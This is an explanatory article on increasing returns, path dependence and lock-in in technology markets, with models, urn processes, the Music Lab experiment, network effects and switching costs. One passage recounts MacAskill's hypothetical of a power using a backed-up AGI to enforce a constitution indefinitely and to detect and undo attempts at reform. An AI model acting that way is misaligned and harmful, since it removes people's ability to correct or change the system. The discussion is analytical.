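# Increasing returns, path dependence and lock-in, from technology markets to AI systems

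## What positive feedback, path dependence and lock-in mean

Economists use the concepts of increasing returns, path dependence and lock-in to explain how a product, technical standard or custom can come to dominate its rivals and stay dominant for decades. In the textbook market, supplying a product costs more as demand for it grows, which keeps any one option from taking the whole market. In some markets, however, an option becomes more attractive as more people choose it. A small early lead can then grow until hardly anyone chooses anything else, and people may find it hard to switch even if they come to dislike the dominant option. Economists worked out much of the theory in the 1980s, using examples such as typewriter keyboards and car engines. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since adopted these terms.

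### Left or right

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) imagines an island where cars arrive more or less all at once. Drivers may keep to the left or the right and have no preference between them, but each side becomes a better choice as more drivers use it. At first, drivers use both sides. Then one side happens to get far enough ahead that other drivers adopt it, and eventually every car on the island keeps to that side. Which side it is may depend on how a few drivers react, a dog running into the road, or the position of some traffic lights. Arthur calls these "small events".

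In the island's runaway phase, drivers still use both sides of the road, and each driver who picks the left makes the left a better choice for the next. In the settled phase, everybody drives on the left, and the arrangement lasts because nobody gains by being the only one to switch.

Suppose the value of a side to a driver equals the percentage of cars already on it. If 51% of cars keep left and 49% keep right, the left is worth two points more, which is enough to sway a driver who has no preference. At 95 to 5, it is worth 90 points more. Now suppose the island's government offers ten points to anyone who keeps right. At 54 to 46, the offer outweighs the left's lead of eight points, so the next drivers go right. At 95 to 5, the same offer covers only a ninth of the gap, and nobody moves. The government would have to offer more than 90 points, or get enough drivers to switch at the same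 moment to put the right ahead, after which the others would follow without an offer.

The same payoffs apply throughout. When nearly equal numbers drive on each side, the payoffs widen the gap, and when almost everyone drives on the left, they give a driver who strays to the right a strong reason to return. The economic historian Paul A. David (2000) argues in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* that an early accident selects one of several possible stable outcomes but does not create the stability. The dog may explain why the islanders first settled on the left, but the payoffs explain why they still drive there.

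### The vocabulary

*Positive feedback* is a process in which a change causes more change in the same direction. "Positive" does not mean good here, since a bank run is also positive feedback. One economic form is *increasing returns to adoption*, where the payoff from choosing an option rises with the number who have already chosen it. Under *diminishing returns*, the payoff falls as more people choose the option. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as engineers run out of suitable dam sites. In the later *Increasing Returns*, Arthur uses Norway to show that hydropower and petroleum share the market once the good sites are gone.

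Increasing returns to adoption have more than one source. A *network effect*, which many economists call a "network externality", arises because users gain from using what other users use, and the fax machine is a standard example. *Learning by using*, a term that Arthur takes from the economist Nathan Rosenberg, arises because experience with a technology helps people improve it. Supersonic aircraft improved rapidly once actual designs had spent time in the air. The two sources can behave differently when users leave. Engineers keep what they learned from an aircraft after an airline grounds it, whereas a fax machine loses value each time someone unplugs another one. The island example is a pure network effect, because cars driving in the left-hand lane don't make the road itself any better.

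*Path dependence* means that the long-run outcome depends on the order of earlier events, not only on preferences, costs and technology. The economic historian Douglas Puffert gives the example of railway track. More than half of the world's routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches because George Stephenson, who built early British railways, had worked with that gauge on coal tramways near Newcastle and kept using it.

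David's formal account of path dependence uses absorbing states, which a process can enter but not leave. A process with only one absorbing state, which it can always reach, will end there, so its history makes no difference in the long run. If a process has two absorbing states, events along the way can determine which one it reaches, as on the island, where the two states are all-left and all-right.

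Path dependence differs from chaos, the extreme sensitivity of some systems to their starting point, though the two are easily confused. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of path dependence, compared them. David rejects the comparison, and Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, also distinguishes the two. A chaotic system in the mathematical sense is deterministic, so it does the same thing every time it starts from exactly the same point. The island, by contrast, can start twice with no cars on the road and end up driving on the left once and on the right the other time, because different things happened in between.

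*Lock-in* is a settled outcome that no single participant gains by leaving and that small incentives do not shift. Game theorists would call it a Nash equilibrium, in which each person's choice is the best reply to everyone else's. David describes it as a region that a system, once inside, leaves only when an outside force or shock intervenes. Under this definition, the outcome need not be bad. Liebowitz and Margolis, on David's reading, reserve the word for a much stranger situation, in which everybody knows that they would all gain by moving together, even after paying every cost of the move, but they stay put. David answers that sensible people would not remain there long enough for anyone to study them. Some of the disagreement over whether lock-in is common therefore comes from different definitions of the term.

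### Arthur's four properties

After the island example, Arthur presents a mathematical model of two technologies competing for adopters. Under diminishing returns the result is efficient, flexible, predictable and ergodic, but under increasing returns the market can lose all four properties. He defines them precisely, using xₙ for one technology's share of the market after n people have chosen.

*The outcome may be inefficient.* Arthur counts a process as efficient if adopters never pass over a version that would have brought higher returns than the one they took. A process can fail this test even when each person picks the best version on offer, because an undeveloped option that looks poor today might have overtaken the leader if it had been used as much. The outcome isn't always inefficient, though. Left and right are probably equally good, so the islanders lose nothing by settling on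 either. David goes further in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, arguing that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure.

*The outcome may be inflexible.* A market is flexible, in Arthur's sense, if an arbitrarily small change in one technology's payoff, made at any stage, can still alter how many people choose it later. After lock-in, the gap between the leader and the rest keeps widening, so a small subsidy no longer changes what people choose. Arthur warns that a government trying to keep both road and rail healthy may find that a small subsidy fails to revive the one that has fallen behind, while a large subsidy drives out the other. If the government clearly prefers one, it does best to promote it at the outset.

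*The outcome may be unpredictable.* A market is predictable if an observer can write down forecasts fₙ in advance whose error |fₙ − xₙ| shrinks to zero with probability one. With increasing returns, an observer who knows all the preferences and costs can predict that one technology will take the market and can calculate the odds for each, but cannot predict which one will win. Arthur's small events are those too fine for the observer's model to include, so they need not be random in any deeper sense. Someone who knew about the dog in advance could have forecast the side.

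*The outcome may be non-ergodic*, which means roughly that small events can have a lasting effect on it. Suppose two different runs of small events produce market shares xₙ and x′ₙ. The process is ergodic if the difference |xₙ − x′ₙ| almost always shrinks to zero, because the accidents average out. On the island they do not, so a historian who finds all the cars on the left would be wrong to infer that the left must have been the better side.

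These are properties of a model, and Arthur notes their limits. Two technologies can share a market if the gains from learning run out and payoffs level off. He left it to empirical work to show how much of the actual economy fits the model.

### Where the ideas came from

Alfred Marshall, the leading British economist of his day, considered the puzzle in 1890, before the theory existed. He asked what would happen if several firms competed and each had costs that fell as it grew. He concluded that one firm would end up with the industry, but he could say only that it would be "whichever firm first gets a good start". Economists were long uncomfortable with a problem that had several answers. Arthur (1994), in *Preface to Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy*, recalls a lunch at Berkeley in 1987 at which one respected economist told him that increasing returns did not exist,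 and another added that if they did, "we couldn't allow them".

A separate line of thought began with inherited equipment. In 1915 the American economist Thorstein Veblen mocked the "silly little bobtail carriages" of British goods trains. They had been adequate in their time, and Britain kept them because its tracks, terminals and shunting gear all fitted them. Veblen was concerned more with parts that have to match than with a growing number of adopters. Puffert traces this line through Marvin Frankel and Charles Kindleberger in the 1950s and 1960s to David. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), an article on the typewriter keyboard, made path dependence widely known among economists.

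Arthur had trained as an electrical engineer, so he knew positive feedback from circuits. In 1979 he read molecular biology and thermodynamics, where he found reactions that could go in more than one direction. This suggested a way past Marshall's difficulty: economists could model the build-up of a market as a random process and watch one end state emerge, rather than ask which one theory ought to pick. By Arthur's account, he and David argued about typewriters at Stanford for two years, with David raising the standard objection that if a better keyboard existed, people would be using it. Journals repeatedly rejected Arthur's 1983 paper, which appeared in 1989. Page says it has been cited more than 13,000 times.

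How much of this was new is disputed. In *The Legend of Arthur*, Krugman objected in 1998 to a magazine story that traced the idea of increasing returns to Arthur. His supplement, *An Increasing Returns Chronology*, lists models that Michael Spence, Avinash Dixit, Joseph Stiglitz and others built between 1975 and 1978. Krugman is plainly right about increasing returns in general, and Arthur names forerunners as far back as Adam Smith in the preface to his book. Arthur's contribution was narrower. In the *Foreword* to the same book, Arrow singles out models that are dynamic and random, so that "the object of study is a history".

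### Outcomes that stay and goals that someone pursues

Writers on AI use "lock-in" more broadly. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by the founder of Formation Research, applies the term to any feature of the world that becomes stable for centuries or longer. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, notes that such stability could result either from people having no good way out of a state of affairs or from powerful agents who are able to change it but keep choosing not to.

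MacAskill's example of deliberate maintenance is a dominant world power that wants to fix a constitution forever. It builds an artificial general intelligence (roughly, an AI system with the full range of human intellectual abilities) and gives it the goal of enforcing that constitution. The power stores copies of the system in several places in case somebody destroys one, and it periodically reloads the original to check that later versions still pursue that goal. Neither the island nor the keyboard market, as David describes it, has anything like this. In that market, buyers and typists choose freely and without any conspiracy, and their separate decisions are enough to hold the standard in place.

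The two kinds of stability can look the same from outside, because in both cases the old state returns after someone tries to change it. But they call for different plans from anyone who wants a change. The islanders need one well-organised day on which everybody switches sides, and the new side will then hold for the same reason the old one did. One such day would achieve little against the constitution's enforcer, which can detect the attempt, restore a lost copy and prepare for the next try. Reformers would have to change its goal or take away its means of acting. Anyone who mistakes the first situation for the second will look for a culprit who does not exist, and anyone who makes the opposite mistake will put their effort into one big push that is undone within a week.

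The distinction is harder to draw with AI companies, platforms and software agents, because many of them pursue their own goals and react to one another quickly. Their fixed reactions might restore an outcome after a disturbance even though none of them was aiming at it. A capable defender of an outcome would find new ways to restore it when the disturbance changes. It is an open question whether an outcome that nobody aimed at could also return in new ways, and the fact that it has lasted does not answer it.

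## How a chance early lead becomes a permanent one

Buyers of most products have preferences and disagree with one another, unlike the islanders, who did not care which side of the road they drove on. In the mathematical model that follows the island example in the 1983 paper, Arthur therefore gives adopters different tastes, then works out how the order in which they arrive can still lead the whole market to adopt one technology.

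### Two technologies and two kinds of adopter

Technologies A and B compete to replace an outdated machine. People choose one at a time, each when their old machine wears out, and they have to decide on the spot and keep what they choose. Half of them, the R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B. Everyone knows what both technologies offer at that moment and picks the one that benefits them more. Nobody owns A or B, so nobody can cut its price or advertise it.

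The payoffs depend on taste and on the numbers nA and nB who have already chosen each technology.

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| S-type | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

R-types prefer A, so aR is larger than bR. S-types prefer B, so bS is larger than aS. The numbers r and s measure how much each earlier adopter adds to the payoff. They are positive under increasing returns, negative under diminishing returns and zero if adoption makes no difference.

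The only element of chance is the order in which people choose. Arthur's observer knows every number in the table but not when each person's machine will wear out, so to that observer the next person to choose is equally likely to be an R-type or an S-type. If everyone were the same type, the order would not matter. The first person would choose the technology that type prefers, which would make it even more attractive, and everyone else would choose it too.

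Puffert gives a version with simple numbers, adapted from Arthur. At the start, each type gets 10 from its favourite technology and 8 from the other, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. Suppose five R-types, who prefer A, arrive first and all take A. The next arrival is an S-type, who prefers B and still takes it, because B is worth 10 to them and A only 8.5. In this early phase everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead, nA − nB, is a random walk that rises by one with each R-type and falls by one with each S-type.

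A large enough lead outweighs taste. An S-type gets 8 + 0.1nA from A and 10 + 0.1nB from B, and these are equal when A is 20 ahead. If adopters switch when the payoffs are equal, the market tips at a lead of 20. From then on both types choose A, and its lead can only grow. B wins in the same way if it gets 20 ahead. A lead of 20 in either direction is an *absorbing barrier*, a point from which the walk does not return.

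A fair random walk takes 20 × 20 = 400 steps on average to get 20 away from its starting point, so the market tips after 400 adopters on average. The number varies widely, with a standard deviation of about 326 and a minimum of 20. If the market tips at the 400th adopter, the tally is 210 to 190. The winner has only 52.5% of the market at that point and does not reach 95% until 3,800 people have adopted, so someone watching only market shares would not notice the market tip.

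Under diminishing returns, the same barriers become *reflecting barriers*, which push the lead back toward zero. If each earlier adopter subtracts 0.1, R-types stop choosing A once A is more than 20 ahead, and both types then choose the technology that is behind. After 10,000 adopters the lead is still at most about 20, and each technology has almost exactly half the market. With constant returns there are no barriers. The lead tends to move further from zero, typically reaching about 100 after 10,000 adopters, but that is only 1% of the total, so the shares again approach one half.

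### What a lead is worth

While the increasing-returns market is still open, A's chance of winning is its lead plus 20, divided by 40. With no lead the chance is 50%, and with a lead of 10 it is 75%. Each adopter who arrives before the market tips changes that chance by 2.5 percentage points, whether they are the first or the three-hundredth. Later adopters have no effect on it, so "early" in this model means any time before the tipping point.

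The cost of reversing the outcome rises with the lead. Once A has won, an S-type will take B only for a subsidy of more than 0.1 times the lead, minus 2. This is close to zero just after tipping, 8 when A is 100 ahead, and 98 when A is 1,000 ahead. An R-type, who preferred A from the start, needs 4 more at any given lead. The subsidy has no upper limit, because value depends on the number of past adopters and each new adopter of A adds 0.1. On the island, the gap could not exceed 100 points because the value of a side depended on its percentage of cars.

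Arthur's general formula for A's chance of winning comes from an old problem called the gambler's ruin, in which a gambler bets one coin at a time until reaching a target or going broke. Let U be the lead at which S-types switch to A, and L the deficit at which R-types switch to B. The payoff table gives

U = (bS − aS)/s and L = (aR − bR)/r.

Every step is a fair bet, so the average final position must equal the starting position, which is zero. If p is the chance that the walk reaches U before it reaches −L, then pU − (1 − p)L = 0, and p = L/(L + U). Substituting the two expressions gives

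p = s(aR − bR) / [s(aR − bR) + r(bS − aS)].

The result is exact when U and L are whole numbers and ties count as switching. The 1983 working paper instead gives the chance as r(aS − bS)/[s(aR − bR) + r(aS − bS)], which cannot be right because it comes to −0.2 divided by zero with Puffert's numbers. The corrected formula gives the correct value of one half.

The technology whose natural supporters care most about what others use is more likely to lose. If each earlier adopter is worth 0.2 to an S-type but still 0.1 to an R-type, S-types give up on B when A is only 10 adopters ahead, while R-types stay with A until it is 20 behind. A then wins two times out of three.

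So far the two types have arrived in equal numbers. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix that treats the model as a Markov chain, also gives the formula for unequal numbers. In Puffert's example, A wins 69% of the time if 51% of arrivals are R-types, and 98% of the time if 55% are, which leaves little to chance. Chance matters more when feedback is stronger. If every earlier adopter adds 0.5 instead of 0.1, the barriers move in to a lead of 4, and A wins only 69% of the time with the same 55% majority, because the market often tips before enough people have arrived for the majority to show.

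### How strong the feedback has to be

In the two-type model, everyone switches at the same lead. A second family of models does without the sharp switch and makes the popular option more likely at every stage. Its ancestor is Pólya's urn, which starts with one red and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour, then repeats this indefinitely. The chance of drawing red always equals the share of red balls. Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski (1987), in *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure*, studied urns in which that chance can be a more complicated function of the share. A common version, for two options and a current share x, sets the chance that the next adopter chooses the first option at

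x^γ / (x^γ + (1 − x)^γ).

The exponent γ measures the strength of the feedback. The table gives the next adopter's chance of choosing A for three values of it.

| A's current share | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 55% | 60% | 69% |
| 80% | 67% | 80% | 94% |
| 95% | 81% | 95% | 99.7% |

With γ = 0.5, when A has 80% of the market it attracts only two out of three new adopters, so its share falls, and in the long run each option has half the market. With γ = 2, A attracts 94% of them, and its share climbs until almost nobody chooses B. At γ = 1, Pólya's original case, the share has no tendency to move either way. It settles because each new ball changes the share less than the one before, but it can settle at any value. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely.

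Popularity makes an option more attractive in all three columns, so increasing returns to adoption are not enough for one option to take over. An option's attractiveness has to grow more than in proportion to its number of adopters.

Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, explain why the boundary falls at exactly γ = 1. They give each option its own clock, which rings whenever that option gains an adopter. The time to go from k adopters to k + 1 is random, with an average of 1/k^γ. The order in which the two clocks ring then has the same probabilities as the order of draws from the urn. With γ = 2, the average time to gain infinitely many adopters is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64. One option reaches infinitely many adopters while its rival still has a finite number, and the rival never gains another. With γ = 1, the sum is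 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so both options keep gaining adopters for ever. The same test works for any rule that makes an option with k adopters attractive in proportion to F(k): one option ends up with every new adopter if, and only if, the sum of 1/F(k) is finite. *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024) extends the test to feedback that is itself partly random.

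Feedback above 1 can settle a young market almost at once. If γ = 2 and each option starts with one adopter, the first newcomer makes the count two to one, and the next chooses the leader with probability 4/5. If newcomers keep choosing the leader, that probability rises to 9/10, then 16/17, and so on. The product of these probabilities, about 54%, is the chance that nobody else ever chooses the other option.

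In a larger market the same percentage lead is much safer. Gottfried and Grosskinsky cite a theorem for two equally attractive rivals. For γ = 2, it implies that a lead of 101 to 99 gives roughly a 60% chance of taking the market, while a lead of 10,100 to 9,900 gives about 99%. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* has a similar result for γ above 1, that in an already large market an option with a 52% share will almost certainly never fall back to 51%. The first few adopters move the odds most in these urns, unlike in the two-type model, where each adopter before the tipping point moved them equally.

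An option can lead permanently without dominating the market. When γ lies between 0.5 and 1, one option eventually takes the lead and keeps it for ever, even though its share shrinks towards one half. Its lead in number of adopters keeps growing, but more slowly than the market. The fact that the same firm has been first for years therefore does not by itself show lock-in.

We can add a difference in quality to the urn by multiplying each option's attractiveness by a fixed number. At γ = 1, the better option ends up with nearly the whole market however badly it starts. Above 1, either option can win, and the better one only has better odds. Gottfried and Grosskinsky warn that feedback functions of this sort "can barely be measured in real systems", so γ may be hard to estimate for actual markets.

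### Eight histories of the same songs

It is hard to tell whether a hit song owes its success to chance, partly because nobody can rerun the year to see whether it would become a hit again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) addressed this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by building a music website, later known as the Music Lab, and running several copies of it at the same time.

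The experiment's website offered visitors 48 songs by bands hardly anyone had heard of. A visitor could play a song, rate it from one to five stars and then download it free. The site randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds", whose members could also see how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world. The eight groups differed only by chance, so any difference between their charts beyond ordinary sampling noise had to come from how visitors responded to earlier downloads in their own world.

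The two experiments had 14,341 participants in all. The first ran from October to December 2004 with 7,149 people, and its website showed the songs in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. The second ran until March 2005 with 7,192 people. In its eight worlds, visitors saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore. Each world had about 700 participants, and each independent group had about 1,400.

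In both experiments, popularity was more unequal in each of the eight worlds than in the independent group. Salganik and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song gets the same number of downloads and close to 1 if one song gets them all. Inequality was greater in the second experiment than in the first.

To measure unpredictability, the researchers compared each song's share of downloads in every pair of worlds and averaged the differences. Two groups of 700 people would differ somewhat even if nobody influenced anybody, and this noise is considerable with only about 17 downloads per song in each world of the first experiment. To estimate the noise, they split the independent group into random halves a thousand times and compared the halves. The worlds differed more than the halves did (p < 0.01 in the first experiment and p < 0.001 in the second), and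 again the gap was wider when the site ranked songs by popularity.

Salganik and colleagues found that a song's success depended partly on its quality, which they measured by its popularity in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. This is roughly what we would expect from the biased version of Arthur's queue, in which an option with much greater underlying appeal usually wins, one with only slightly greater appeal often does not, and stronger feedback gives chance more influence.

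The experiments are weaker evidence about lock-in. Participants gained nothing by downloading the same songs as others, whereas people do gain from sharing a keyboard layout or railway gauge. The download counts were at most a hint about which songs were worth trying. In the second experiment, the most popular songs also appeared at the top of the page, so the results cannot separate trust in other people's taste from the habit of clicking near the top. The median visitor played one song and downloaded none. The two experiments also drew different participants (36% were female in the first and 74% in the second), although Salganik and colleagues doubt that this had much effect.

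The worlds also did not move towards a monopoly. Inequality levelled off well before the last visitors arrived, which looks more like an urn with γ near 1, where shares settle at unequal levels, than one with γ = 2. Seven hundred people may be too few to distinguish the two. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger outside the laboratory, where songs are also advertised and reviewed.

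### Where the model stops working

Arthur's result depends on payoffs that keep rising. If the benefit in Puffert's example stopped growing after 15 adopters, A would never be worth more than 9.5 to an S-type, who gets at least 10 from B. S-types would therefore never switch, and the technologies would share the market indefinitely, as Arthur expected could happen once the gains from learning run out. Payoffs that rise along curves instead of straight lines can have a similar effect, because the lead needed to tip the market may grow as more people adopt. The actual lead follows a random walk, which typically strays from its starting point by about the square root of the number of steps. If the lead needed grows sufficiently faster than that, the market may never tip.

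The conclusion that one side is certain to win also depends on an endless supply of adopters. With Puffert's original numbers but only 100 adopters, the market would tip in about 9% of cases. In the rest, both technologies would still be in use when the last adopter arrived.

If adopters' tastes differ by degrees and not just by type, the tipping point is less sharp. Adopters switch a few at a time as the lead grows, and the random walk becomes gradually more lopsided without ever meeting a hard barrier. Arthur expected that one technology could still drive out the other, but thought this would depend heavily on how closely adopters' preferences were correlated. Lasting differences among users can keep two technologies in use, as happened in cotton spinning. Ring frames were more efficient than the older spinning mules but could use only a narrow range of cotton. Because manufacturers had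 access to different grades, the two machines shared the market until the 1920s. Dosi, Ermoliev and Kaniovski (1991), in *Generalized Urn Schemes and Technological Dynamics*, later built an urn model in which the pool of adopters divides as people with imperfect information learn about the new technologies.

The model's adopters also never look ahead. They cannot wait, and their payoff depends only on what others have already done. That is reasonable for a machine that improves with experience, since each buyer keeps the version on sale at the time, but less so for a standard, whose value to today's buyer depends on how many people will use it in ten years. In the original model, an S-type would still choose B when A leads by 10. But an S-type who knows that A now has a 75% chance of taking the market, and who fears being left with an abandoned standard, may already do better to choose A.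 Others will reason in the same way, and the market tips at a lead of 10 or fewer instead of 20. Expectations "founded on very little" can fulfil themselves in this way, and *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) adds that even rational expectations can make lock-in worse. Foresight could also work against a poor outcome if the better technology had an owner who could afford to sell it at a loss until it was ahead, but neither technology in the model has an owner.

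## What holds a settled outcome in place

The adopters in Arthur's model choose once and never reconsider. The model therefore explains how one technology comes to attract every newcomer, but not why existing users stay. In practice, users get many chances to switch as machines wear out, contracts expire and new staff arrive. For an outcome to last for decades, they must keep having reasons to stay. Economists have found several forces that can provide such reasons, often in combination.

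### Waiting for the others to move

People often choose a product partly by how many others they expect to use it. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, modelled a market in which buyers must decide before they know how many others will buy. Other users may add to a product's value directly, as with telephones, or indirectly, as when a popular computer attracts more software or mechanics know how to repair a common make of car. A buyer will pay up to r + v(y), where r is what the product would be worth to that buyer if nobody else used it, and v(y) is the value of belonging to a network of y users. Each buyer has a different r, but v is the same for everyone. In equilibrium, the network sizes that buyers expect match the actual ones.

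A numerical example shows how expectations can determine whether two firms share a market or one takes it all. The firms sell incompatible products that cost nothing to make. The keenest buyer has an r, the value of the product without a network, of £10. Each £1 step down in r adds another thousand buyers, including some with a negative r, who want the product only if others have it. A network of y thousand users adds v(y) = 39.2y/(y + 14.4) pounds to what anyone will pay, which is £14 for 8,000 users and £20 for 15,000. If buyers expect each firm to have 8,000 users, each sells 8,000 units at £8. If they expect the first firm to have 15,000 users and the second to have none, the first sells 15,000 units at £15 and the second sells nothing. Even if the second firm gave its product away, the keenest buyer would gain only £10 from it, compared with £15 from the first firm's product. Costs and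 tastes are the same in both cases. Only the expectations differ, and in both cases they prove correct.

The model doesn't explain where expectations come from. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, argues that people who have lived through the same past expect the same things of one another, so they can coordinate without anyone directing them. An islander expects oncoming cars to keep left because they did so yesterday. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, point out that expectations based on the past can also leave an established firm with little reason to improve its offer, when buyers judge who will win by past market shares rather than current offers.

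In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) found that the benefits of a common standard cannot trap an industry in an old one when a better one is available, provided all the firms have the same preferences and complete information. The last firm to decide will switch if all the others have, because it wants to be compatible with them. The firm before it knows this, so it will also switch if every firm ahead of it has. The same reasoning applies to each earlier firm, so the first can switch, confident that the rest will follow.

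The chain can break when firms are unsure what the others want. Suppose two firms would each gain 4 if both moved to a new standard, but a firm that moved alone would lose 6. Each would follow if the other went first. A firm that thinks the other will follow with probability p expects to gain 4p − 6(1 − p) by going first, which is positive only if p is above 60%. If both firms want the change but each thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other does, neither moves, and both miss a gain of 4. This is called *excess inertia*, where users stay with an old standard although they would gain by moving together. The problem can be worse in a larger group. If a firm thinks each of four others has an independent 80% chance of following, the chance that all four will follow is only 41%.

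Talking can help, and in the two-firm example an honest conversation would be enough. It is less likely to work when people disagree about what to switch to. Farrell and Klemperer highlight the case where users have histories with different networks and each group would prefer the others to join its own.

Switching is also harder when people can't all move at once. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) considers a gradual transition from a standard that already has many users. The first people to adopt the new standard have hardly anyone to share it with, so they bear most of the temporary burden of incompatibility, while later adopters join a network that others have built. The new standard may never get started even if the later gains would exceed the early losses. The owner of the old standard may keep a competitor out permanently with a temporary price cut that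 wins over those first few customers.

The 1986 article also finds an opposing force. As people leave the old standard, those who remain have fewer people to share it with, and those who leave have no reason to consider this loss. Newcomers may therefore rush to a new standard even when keeping the old one would have been better overall, which Farrell and Saloner call *excess momentum*. The theory gives no general reason to think that markets change too slowly, and a standard may have lasted a long time because changing it was never worthwhile.

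### Parts that have to fit each other

A standard also persists through the equipment and skills that people have built around it. In his early articles on path dependence, David named three conditions for lock-in, which Puffert sets out as follows:

- *Technical interrelatedness.* The parts of a system have to fit each other.
- *Increasing returns to common use.* Each user gains when others use the same technique.
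- *Quasi-irreversible investment.* Users cannot recover what they have spent on equipment or training if they switch.

Irreversible investment by itself keeps an old technology in use only until the equipment wears out. A factory's old machine might cost £60,000 a year to run, while a better type would cost £80,000 a year, including the purchase price. The owner sensibly keeps the old machine, because the money spent on it can't be recovered. But once it wears out, a new machine of the old type would cost £100,000 a year, including the purchase price, so the owner buys the better type.

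Interrelated parts can keep an old system in place indefinitely. If a factory has ten machines that pass work to each other and one wears out, its replacement has to be of the old type when only that type fits the other nine. The same thing happens when the next machine wears out, so after some years the factory may have replaced every original machine and still use the original system. Railways have kept their track gauge in this way, since they almost never replace all their track and all their wheels at the same time.

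Someone who owns ten machines can decide to replace them all in one weekend. Coordinating the replacement is much harder when the machines belong to different people, and harder still when each owner also benefits from being compatible with neighbours and customers. Puffert concludes that interrelated parts and the benefits of common use together rule out gradual change and make rapid change expensive, because somebody has to organise it. Irreversible investment raises the cost further, since the people who switch must abandon equipment and skills that still work.

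### The cost of leaving a supplier

A customer who does not care what anyone else uses can still find it hard to switch products. Farrell and Klemperer say a *switching cost* arises when a customer wants purchases made at different times to work together, as with a printer and its cartridges, or software and the files it has saved. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence (1995)*, an online essay, uses the term more widely to include both the effort of obtaining and learning a new technology and the value of the network left behind. A typist who changed keyboard layouts alone would face both.

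Sellers can charge for this reluctance to move. Suppose a service costs £100 a year to provide, and a customer values the time and trouble of changing supplier at £30. If rivals offer the service to new customers for £100 in the second year, the present supplier can charge its existing customers up to £130 before they leave. Suppliers expect this extra £30, so competition for new customers drives the first year's price down to £70. Over two years the customer pays £200, the same as if switching had been effortless. Farrell and Klemperer call this "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing.

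In this simple case the customer can't easily leave but is no worse off for it. Farrell and Klemperer think the outcome is usually worse. A customer who can choose how much of the service to buy will buy too much at £70 and too little at £130. The prices also distort decisions about when to switch, since a customer may leave for an introductory offer even if the new supplier is no better at providing the service. Firms may compete for the future profit with wasteful marketing instead of lower prices. On balance, Farrell and Klemperer judge that switching costs are more likely to raise average prices than to lower them.

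Switching costs do not always protect the largest firm, however. Often a firm has to charge its old and new customers the same price. If a firm with 90,000 old customers cuts its annual price from £130 to £100 to attract new ones, it gives up £2.7 million a year from the old. A firm with 1,000 old customers gives up only £30,000. The small firm is therefore more willing to cut its price, so it wins most of the new customers, and the large firm's share tends to shrink. Farrell and Klemperer call this the "fat-cat effect". It encourages small firms to enter a market where new customers keep arriving, although an entrant that needs to win over many existing customers still faces the full switching cost.

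High switching costs can keep every existing customer in place while a rival takes over the market by winning new ones. Network effects are more likely to preserve the leading product, because new customers want to join the larger network even though they have no switching costs of their own. Farrell and Klemperer use the term *collective switching costs* when early buyers' choices constrain later ones in this way.

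### People who profit from the outcome

These forces work even if nobody wants the outcome to last, but a settled outcome usually suits some people better than the alternatives, and they can use the income or authority it gives them to preserve it. Compatibility between rival products is a common point of conflict. If the two firms in the numerical case above made their products compatible, all their customers would belong to one network, and each firm would sell about 11,300 units at £11.30. The combined gains of firms and buyers, before the cost of making the products compatible, would rise to about £513,000, from about £338,000 when the first firm had the whole market. But the first firm would refuse to make its product compatible, because its profit would fall from £225,000 to £128,000.

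This agrees with Katz and Shapiro's general finding that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would make people better off overall. Smaller firms tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth. A small firm's support for an open standard therefore doesn't show that the standard is a good idea.

A larger firm cannot always secure its lead by making its product incompatible with a rival's. Chen, Doraszelski and Harrington (2009) modeled competition over time between firms that can each choose whether to make their products compatible. When the gap in customers grows and the larger firm withdraws compatibility, the smaller firm cuts its prices to win customers back. Once the gap has narrowed, both firms again gain from compatible products. As long as network effects are not too strong, this prevents either firm from dominating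 the market in the long run.

Similar conflicts occur inside organisations. In *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence*, Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2020) include political processes among the mechanisms that can make a pattern of behaviour reinforce itself, along with learning, coordination, emotional reactions and biases in judgement. A department that runs a company's main product may win a larger budget because that product earns the most, then use its larger size to win the next budget argument. New products get less money and stay less profitable, so the department appears to have been right.

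Sydow and colleagues add that a locked-in organisation still has some room for small variations, which they compare to a corridor. They also distinguish the moment when an organisation loses the ability to change from the moment when this starts to hurt it, which they call a *rationality shift*. This shift occurs when circumstances change and a once-profitable pattern becomes a handicap, as happened to Kodak and Polaroid when photography became digital. Until then, the managers who benefit from the pattern can point to good results.

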